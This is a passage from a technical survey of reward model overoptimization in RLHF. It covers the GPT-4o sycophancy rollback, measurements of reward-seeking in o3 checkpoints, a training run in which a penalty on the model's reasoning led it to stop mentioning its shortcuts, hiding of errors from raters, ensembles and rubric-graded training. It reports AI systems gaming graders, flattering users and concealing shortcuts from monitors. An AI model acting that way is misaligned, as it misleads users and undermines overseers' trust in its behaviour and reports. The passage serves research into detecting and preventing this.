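| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | multiplied by 12 |

In this example, two small adjustments that each look harmless are enough to switch the policy from avoiding flattery to preferring it, even though neither signal has changed or become less accurate.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions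 against the positive test results and decided to release the model.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this error. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Training had already rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so good ratings in the test were little evidence that it had improved in other ways.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that behaviour problems will be grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

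Users became less active with version 12 of Meta's chat characters, which contradicted the reward model, whereas users who tried the GPT-4o update seemed to like it. A signal that predicted their ratings perfectly might therefore have produced the same model or a worse one. The fault was that quick ratings differed from considered judgments. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

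It is still unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI calls its assessment early, and it did not publish results from training the same model without that signal. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Policies that predict what the grader wants

A policy can exploit all of these errors without knowing that a reward model exists. But a capable model may also learn about the process that grades it and work out what it will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor.

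Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims for a high grade acts the same as one that aims to do what its developers intended. Asking a model to choose between the two aims doesn't work well either, because some models identified the question as a test and gave the answer they inferred the testers wanted.

The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards a compact way of writing loops in Python, called a list comprehension, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. In the other version, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

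grader gap = share of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers for-loops

Suppose a model uses list comprehensions 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. The 40-point gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. A negative gap would mean that it sides with the users. The comparison needs both copies because frequent mentions of list comprehensions in the documents might make any model use them more. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, explains that setting the grader against another authority also rules out the possibility that the model assumes users want whatever the grader wants.

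To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the authority it had learned to please. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, versus 33 for the original model.

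The researchers then applied the method to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 programming evaluations, grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

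In a more worrying test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set said that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
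| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke the promise about as often as usual when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task. Most of the gap came from the other copy, which became much more honest once it believed that the grader rewards honesty. This is good evidence that the late model's honesty depended on what it expected to be rewarded. An evaluation that visibly rewards honesty could therefore make such a model look far more honest than it usually is.

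This behaviour arises differently from exploitation that begins when a policy stumbles on an error. Apologies spread only if the policy produces some and the reward model scores them highly. In the experiment, neither copy earned any reward for breaking or keeping a promise after reading the documents, so a new belief about the grader was enough to change what the model did. A reward-seeking policy could therefore exploit an error as soon as it learns of it, without the gradual rise in frequency that might alert developers. This is close to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

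If developers correct the score for apologies, further training should make needless apologies rarer. But if a policy is tracking the grader, the correction may only teach it what the grader now rewards, and it will look for the next error. Højmark and colleagues point out, however, that exploiting a grader does not prove reward-seeking. A model can learn a narrow trick, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about rewards.

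Models sometimes write down their reasoning about how to satisfy a grader. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed that a grader would reward even ones. A late version of the o3 model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would therefore miss some cases.

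The study's o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the numbers don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. The documents about programming style described graders for tasks with checkable answers, such as programs that must pass tests, rather than reward models fitted to human preferences. The results show that reinforcement learning can make a policy more responsive to its grader, but the study did not measure how large this effect is when the policy is trained against a learned reward model.

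### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers might be tempted to penalize models for admitting in their reasoning that they are exploiting a grader. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run that did this by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released.

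Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with exploiting the grader became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of such exploits in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

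A policy can avoid this kind of penalty by giving up the shortcut, which loses the reward it earns, or by not mentioning the shortcut, which loses nothing. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions.

It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the penalty came from a learned model or a fixed rule, so this may not be a case of a reward model's error. The selection works the same way with either. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful for monitoring, though less so than before. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

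## Whether collecting new labels solves the problem

If a policy starts to apologize in every reply, developers can show people some of those replies, collect new labels and retrain the reward model. In its usual form, this remedy repeats the following steps:

1. Sample two outputs for each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have people choose between them.
3. Combine the new labels with those from earlier rounds.
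4. Train a new reward model on the combined labels.
5. Train a new policy against it, starting from either the original reference policy or the latest policy.
6. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

The earlier example about summary length shows why collecting new labels can work well. The original labels covered summaries of 50 to 200 words, and developers would have needed about 3,500 of them to notice that the benefit of extra length was shrinking. Suppose the first round of optimization produces summaries of 400 to 800 words. The reward model predicts that people will choose an 800-word summary over a 400-word one 94% of the time, but they choose the shorter one 88% of the time. A dozen new labels would probably expose the error. Optimization moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates, so labelling those outputs is an efficient way to find its mistakes.

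### Anthropic's weekly rounds

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected new human comparisons during training. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* later proposed collecting them in repeated rounds, an approach called iterated online RLHF, to fix reward models that become unreliable at high scores.

The researchers had seen two signs of this problem. The reward models were less accurate when both replies in a pair had high scores. The researchers also split the labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the models. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other one did. The researchers blamed a shortage of labelled replies with high scores. A policy trained to score highly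 would produce such replies, so they had crowdworkers compare its outputs.

The team collected three sets of helpfulness comparisons. The last came from policies they updated roughly once a week for about five weeks.

| Source of the replies | Comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Mostly best-of-16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| Successive RLHF policies | 22,000 | 67% |

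The final reward model was least accurate on the newest replies, although it had trained on all three kinds. The researchers took this as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart. RLHF also makes a policy's outputs less varied, which limits what people can compare, so the researchers collected replies from several versions of the policy at once.

To check that the gains didn't come only from more labels, the researchers trained two policies with the same settings. One used a reward model fitted to the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and the other used a reward model fitted to about 15,000 comparisons from each set. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence, from human judges rather than a gold model, that it matters which outputs people label. It doesn't show how much the weekly rounds contributed, because a third of the comparisons behind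 the second policy came from best-of-16 sampling.

The final reward model still predicted a much larger improvement than crowdworkers reported. Part of the gap arose because the reward model scored single replies to existing conversations, while in the crowdworkers' tests the competing policies had also written all the earlier replies. Even after five weeks of collecting new labels, the training prompts differed from the conversations people had with the policy.

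### What a formula predicts for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. For one round, the gain in gold score at distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, is d(α − β log d). Suppose developers cover the same distance in k rounds of length d/k, with a new reward model for each. One round then gains

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

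and since log(d/k) is log d − log k, the k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is βd log k more than a single round gives. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

With the invented constants used before, α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, a single round peaks at a distance of 10.3 with a gain of 1.55. Four rounds covering the same distance would gain 3.69. The formula puts the peak for four rounds at four times the distance and four times the gain of a single round, so the fourth round could add as much as the first. That seems too optimistic for a policy that has already improved. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, because they expect the formula to fail at very short distances.

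Gao and colleagues attribute some losses to plain noise, and these losses affect α. Repeated rounds of labeling don't recover them. In the best-of-1,000 example, half of the winning score was error. A new reward model with equally large random errors would waste half of the next round's selection too. Pooling the labels from all rounds could reduce this noise, but then α would no longer be constant.

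Theory also supports collecting labels as the policy changes. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that existing methods can guarantee finding the best policy from a fixed dataset only if its labels cover the whole range of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible 48-token summaries. The paper proves that a finite number of labels can be enough if they are collected during training. The proof assumes that people's choices follow a true reward through the Bradley–Terry formula, so it doesn't cover systematic mistakes by raters.

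### Four rounds with a gold model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF using AlpacaFarm, a dataset and set of tools for simulating human feedback. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the answers. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every version of the experiment eight times.

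After one round, the gold score dropped sharply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. After four rounds in which each policy started again from the reference policy, the score stayed positive even at large KL divergences.

The researchers compared three ways of using the labels. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well but still much better than a single round. These two versions used no more labels than the first round, so most of the protection against collapse seems to come from labelling the newer policies' outputs. Pooling may have worked better simply because it used four times as many labels. A single round with 4,000 labels would have been a useful comparison.

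The gains from collecting new labels shrank after about three rounds, contrary to the prediction from constant α and β. Every version still showed some overoptimization after four rounds. In each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores were close while the policy's outputs stayed similar to the most recently labeled ones, but the two distributions moved apart again as the outputs became less similar.

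Each policy's starting point mattered a lot. Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable choice, though it limits how far the policy can improve. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming too uniform. Starting from a point between the previous round's starting policy and its trained policy gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover. Developers who plan to fix a reward model's errors in the next round should therefore stop training early in the current one, or keep an earlier policy to return to.

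More rounds of labeling and retraining don't guarantee a stable result. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining on that policy's outputs would produce the same reward model. The known proof that retraining converges assumes that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, which is generally not true of RLHF. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, the policy can keep changing even with unlimited new labels.

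### A short delay may be enough

New labels cover outputs from the current policy, but training then changes that policy. Each new reward model therefore starts to go out of date, as Meta's did with every new batch of chats.

Paul Christiano, who co-developed RLHF, gives a reply to this objection in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He considers a setting in which no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. When inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but developers keep retraining it on new data. If they can do this quickly enough, the total damage stays small. He aims for a bound of the form

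total shortfall ≤ constant · ρ · L · √T

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and L is the delay, in decisions, before new data affects the system. Suppose the constant and ρ are both 1 and the delay is 1,000 decisions. The average shortfall per decision is then at most 0.1 after 100 million decisions and 0.01 after 10 billion. Halving the delay halves the bound.

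This is a good reply to the claim that a reward model must always be up to date. The reward model only has to be accurate enough over the distance that the policy moves before the next labels arrive. But Christiano's argument relies on strong assumptions. The standard proof of such a bound doesn't apply to neural networks, though he expects them to behave similarly. The system must also be unable to do anything irreversible, such as corrupting its own training process, before developers can correct it. Christiano also assumes a perfect objective, because he wants to separate the problem of changing inputs from that of finding a good objective. He notes that even when every decision is low-stakes, a situation can get worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

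### Faster labelling and its costs

The delay can be very short in a simulation. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training a 9-billion-parameter language model. A much larger reward model, fitted to real human feedback, simulated the raters.

| Method | When the policy that produces the outputs changes | How the method picks two outputs to compare |
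| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | Never | At random |
| Periodic | Every 25,600 choices | At random |
| Online | Every 64 choices | At random |
| Information-directed | Every 64 choices | By the reward model's uncertainty |

For the last method, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, each making its own prediction. The policy wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the simulated rater compared the two on which these predictions varied most. When the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, for example, the method tended to pair "positive" with "Neutral" rather than with another wording of "positive".

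The information-directed method matched the offline method's results with fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000. The researchers also project that it could match the offline method's results at a billion choices with only a million, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed despite frequent updates. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every output.

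The simulated rater also graded the final policies, so the experiment could not show whether the policies had learned to exploit the rater's errors. The rater also answered instantly, unlike people. Collecting 20,000 choices at 64 per update takes about 313 updates. If people took an hour to return each batch, the labelling alone would take 13 days of work around the clock. Developers can hire more raters to finish each batch sooner, but they can't run the batches in parallel because each batch depends on the policy produced by the previous one.

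Collecting and using new labels also takes computing power. Periodic retraining works better with shorter rounds, but Asghari and colleagues say that training new models so often takes a great deal of it. Their online method adjusts the existing models instead. Choosing the most informative pair means generating 16 responses and using only two. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), another system for choosing which pairs to label, also reports needing substantial computing power. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most RLHF systems still use a fixed set of labels.

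It is also unclear whether choosing which pairs to label helps as much with real people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several such methods on simulated control tasks. When the labels came from crowdworkers, none did better by choosing its pairs than by picking them at random. None predicted the crowdworkers' choices well either, so this was a poor test of whether choosing pairs helps. The researchers had designed their method for labels from a single person, and people may disagree on the same pairs that the reward model is uncertain about.

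### Errors that return with every round

New labels can correct a reward model that mispredicts people's choices, but not the mistakes people make when choosing. In 2022, Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The researchers had not expected them to check many facts.

Suppose that 55% of people prefer a reply with an invented link to the same reply without it. The reward model learns to score the reply with the link higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an invented link by 7.4, so if 1% of replies had one before, 7% have one now. The developers then collect new labels. People still prefer the reply with the link 55% of the time, so the new reward model gives it the same advantage.

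If developers start each round from the reference policy, the share of replies with an invented link stays at 7%. If they continue from the latest policy and measure the KL penalty from there, the odds of an invented link multiply by 7.4 each round, and after four rounds 97% of replies contain one. Every reward model in this example is up to date and correctly predicts what people will choose.

Averaging labels from many raters doesn't remove errors that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument mathematically for raters in distress, and notes that shared working conditions could give many of them the same bias. Its numbers are illustrative, so it doesn't show how common such a bias is.

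Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when raters see only part of what an AI system did, RLHF favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to them, even with unlimited comparisons. The proof assumes that each rater forms a belief about what happened and chooses according to the average value they expect, which is more rational than people usually are.

Lang and colleagues give an example in which an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one −5. A user who sees no error and thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked would value a hidden failure at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, but a failure with a visible error message at −5. An assistant trained on this user's labels therefore learns to hide errors. A suspicious user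 who thinks a clean log means success only 20% of the time would still prefer the hidden failure, valuing it at −2. New labels from either user would reward hiding errors again. Lang and colleagues show that developers can sometimes correct for this if they know what raters can see and what they believe, but in other cases the raters' choices don't contain enough information.

Labels may even get worse as the policy improves. Preliminary results from the reading task in Wen and colleagues' flawed experiment suggest that after the model was trained with RLHF, evaluators made more mistakes and accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. Leaving out comparisons in which crowdworkers had only the weakest preference, as Anthropic did, would not remove confident mistakes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are tired or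 struggle to assess answers may just choose the longer one, and that new biases may appear as the task gets harder.

### When people need a different question

At one stage, Anthropic's policy models recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The models' harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the labelled data, so collecting more labels at high scores might seem like the obvious fix.

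But the crowdworkers had been trying to provoke harmful replies, and at each turn they picked the *more* harmful of two. Their labels gave plenty of information about what to avoid but little about how to respond well to a harmful request, such as by explaining what is wrong with it. More labels of this kind would not have added much. The team partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have people choose the best reply in future.

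Asking raters a better question helps only if they can answer it. When raters pick the better output 75% of the time, their labels are informative. At 55%, developers need about 25 times as many labels to reach the same confidence. At 50%, the labels contain no information about quality, and below 50%, collecting more labels makes the reward model more likely to score the worse output higher.

Asghari and colleagues expect that comparing responses will become too hard for people as AI systems produce more complex ones. They suggest having an AI system explain why one response is better and asking a person to check the explanation. This could make the person's task much easier, but the person could still accept a convincing but wrong explanation.

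## Ensembles, uncertainty penalties and AI judges

Other remedies do not require new human labels. Some are meant to make better use of existing labels, and others replace the reward model with a general language model that grades outputs according to written instructions.

### Combining several reward models

In the best-of-1,000 example, a second reward model with independent errors would have shown that the chosen output was overrated. Developers can apply this check during optimization by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and combining their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

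Suppose three reward models score three summaries of the Reddit post about the first date, and λ is 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Summary | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| With an invented weather forecast | 6.0, 5.0, −2.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| Far too long | 5.2, 5.0, 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

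The mean ranks the summary with the forecast above the ordinary one, because two of the models overrate it. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank it below the ordinary one. But all three rules give the overlong summary the highest score, because every model overrates it.

Taking the minimum also requires the models to share a zero point, which the labels do not determine. If one model added 10 to every summary of this post, its score would never be the minimum, even for the summaries it scored lowest. In *Helping or Herding*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fixed this by adding a small loss term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each labelled pair towards zero.

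Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. In some experiments they made 25% of its labels wrong to imitate disagreement among raters. The five reward models in each ensemble were trained on the same labels and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

In best-of-12,500 sampling, the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average for single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never fell when the ensembles used the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall when they used the mean and the labels were noisy.

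In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

Disagreement among the reward models helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy had moved towards outputs on which the models disagreed.

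### Equally accurate models that disagree

All five reward models in each of these ensembles started from the same pretrained language model. To test whether that matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so accuracy barely distinguished them. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Each model scored its own pick much higher than the other models did, especially those from other pretraining runs. During RLHF, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs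 diverged further, most of all when the KL penalty was weak.

Near-ties between similar summaries could explain some of the different picks, but not the large differences in score. The labels seem to determine the scores of ordinary outputs fairly well, while the scores of optimized outputs seem to depend partly on chance.

If so, an ensemble should work better when its members come from different pretraining runs, and it did. The researchers used a larger reward model to compare best-of-n summaries with the starting policy's summaries. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five models from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble of five from different runs.

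The choice of rule mattered little here, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest reward models. That may be why they mattered more in the work of Coste and colleagues, whose main experiments used even smaller models.

In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the ensemble's rose. This happened least often when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. A language model that had not been trained on the same labels detected more of these declines. The larger reward model had probably learned some of the same errors as the ensemble.

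### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found failures that even their most diverse ensembles did not prevent. About 8% of the labelled replies in the helpfulness data contained a list, and lists were about equally common among chosen and rejected replies. After RLHF against the ensemble, roughly half the policy's replies contained one. Reddit summaries doubled in length. On a third task, which rewarded consistency with a source article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Both changes make it harder to contradict the source.

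Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalize. In the length example, an ensemble of straight lines would fail the same way.

How much an ensemble helps depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the mean of J models:

variance of the ensemble's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

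Here σ² is the variance of each model's error and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

In the best-of-1,000 example, selecting with a single reward model gives an expected true value of 2.3. Averaging five models with independent errors would raise this to 3.0. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, five models would reach 2.56, and an unlimited number would reach only 2.65.

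Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the members' scores alone. If every model overrates polite answers by one point, the scores are the same as if polite answers really were one point better. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as new human labels. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that with a large ensemble, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best according to the members' average score, which includes any bias they share.

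*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over scores instead of a single number. Developers can then optimize a pessimistic average, which gives more weight to the lower scores. For a normal distribution, this average is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, much like the third rule in the table. The approach still depends on the distribution being wide where the model is wrong, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that many methods underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

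### Averaging weights and searching for errors

Scoring every output with five reward models takes about five times as much computation as scoring it with one. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single model. The models generally have to start from the same pretrained network, because separately pretrained networks represent the same features in different places. That excludes the more diverse kind of ensemble that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

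A recent version, *UMM-RM* (2025), copies part of a reward model's network into several "experts", trains them, and uses a weighted average to merge them back into an ordinary network. One shared expert has a fixed weight, and the researchers fit the other weights to a separate set of preferences. When scored by a gold model with 13 billion parameters, the merged reward model resisted overoptimization better than an ordinary one, though the gold model may share some of the merged model's errors.

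Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before the policy exploits them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly but others do not, then adds these answers to the reward model's training data. This made RLHF more stable and improved its results, but required about three times the usual computation. Because the search relies on disagreement, it can miss errors that all the reward models share. It also produces only ordinary language, so it would be unlikely to find the high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found.

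*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained against the resulting reward models stayed closer to the reference policy, and an AI judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase this preference further.

Reward models still make many errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the reward model. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but every model had weak spots. In the "hedge stripping" category, one model did so in only 21.4% of pairs. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

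Developers can't list all such errors in advance, so defences that also work on unfamiliar errors would help. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that this is possible. One model searches for errors, while another learns to recognize exploitative answers from the reward model's internal representations. A detector trained in one domain helped to suppress exploitation in others. But exploitation also transferred between domains. A model trained to game programming tasks became more sycophantic, although it earned no reward for sycophancy.

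### Asking a language model for the score

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Usually, a language model chooses the better output from each pair, and developers train a reward model on those choices. AI labelling is much cheaper than human labelling, but the reward model can still become outdated as the policy's outputs change.

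The researchers therefore also tried using the language model's ratings directly as the reward. The judge reads the instructions and one output, then gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 10. The score is the average rating:

s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

If the judge gives a 20% chance to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, so 7.1 becomes about 0.36. They proposed the method as an answer to staleness because it doesn't use a reward model fitted to earlier outputs.

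Human evaluators preferred the summaries from direct scoring to those of the starting policy 74% of the time. The figure was 68% when the researchers instead trained a reward model on the same judge's choices between pairs. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they preferred those from direct scoring 60% of the time. The judge was a small model that agreed with confident human choices in only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest model the researchers tested.

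This is good evidence from human evaluators that direct scoring can work, but it does not show that staleness was the problem, because direct scoring also avoids any errors from fitting a reward model to the judge's choices. A third version, with a reward model retrained regularly on the judge's choices between new outputs, could separate the two effects.

### Training against a rubric

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubric rewards to train a policy with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. They compared a weak judge with a strong one, and checked both against a panel of three leading models from different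 companies.

Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria on which the judge had started giving the policy credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the panel on medicine and science | Wrong new credit, medicine | Wrong new credit, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
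| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical questions. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, but they were of much the same kinds. For example, both judges gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or was merely on the right topic.

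A strong judge did not make up for an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

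A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. This resembles the recommender example, in which optimization reduced the attributes that the proxy left out. But the evidence is correlational, the verdict without a rubric came from AI models rather than people, and the researchers trained only one policy per setting.

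The drop can be large even when the policy improves at first. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model to check its answers. On science questions, the stronger model's score peaked at 67.5% around step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. The researchers then left a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so that no trick would earn credit every time. With about half the criteria left out, the score still fell, but by less, from 69.8% to about 53%. Stopping near the peak would have given a better score than training either version to the end, if developers could tell when they had reached it.

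Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to detect a failing judge without using an outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. It is a useful warning that the judge is failing, but it can't detect anything the rubric omits.

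*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins. This complements methods that act during training, such as hiding criteria.

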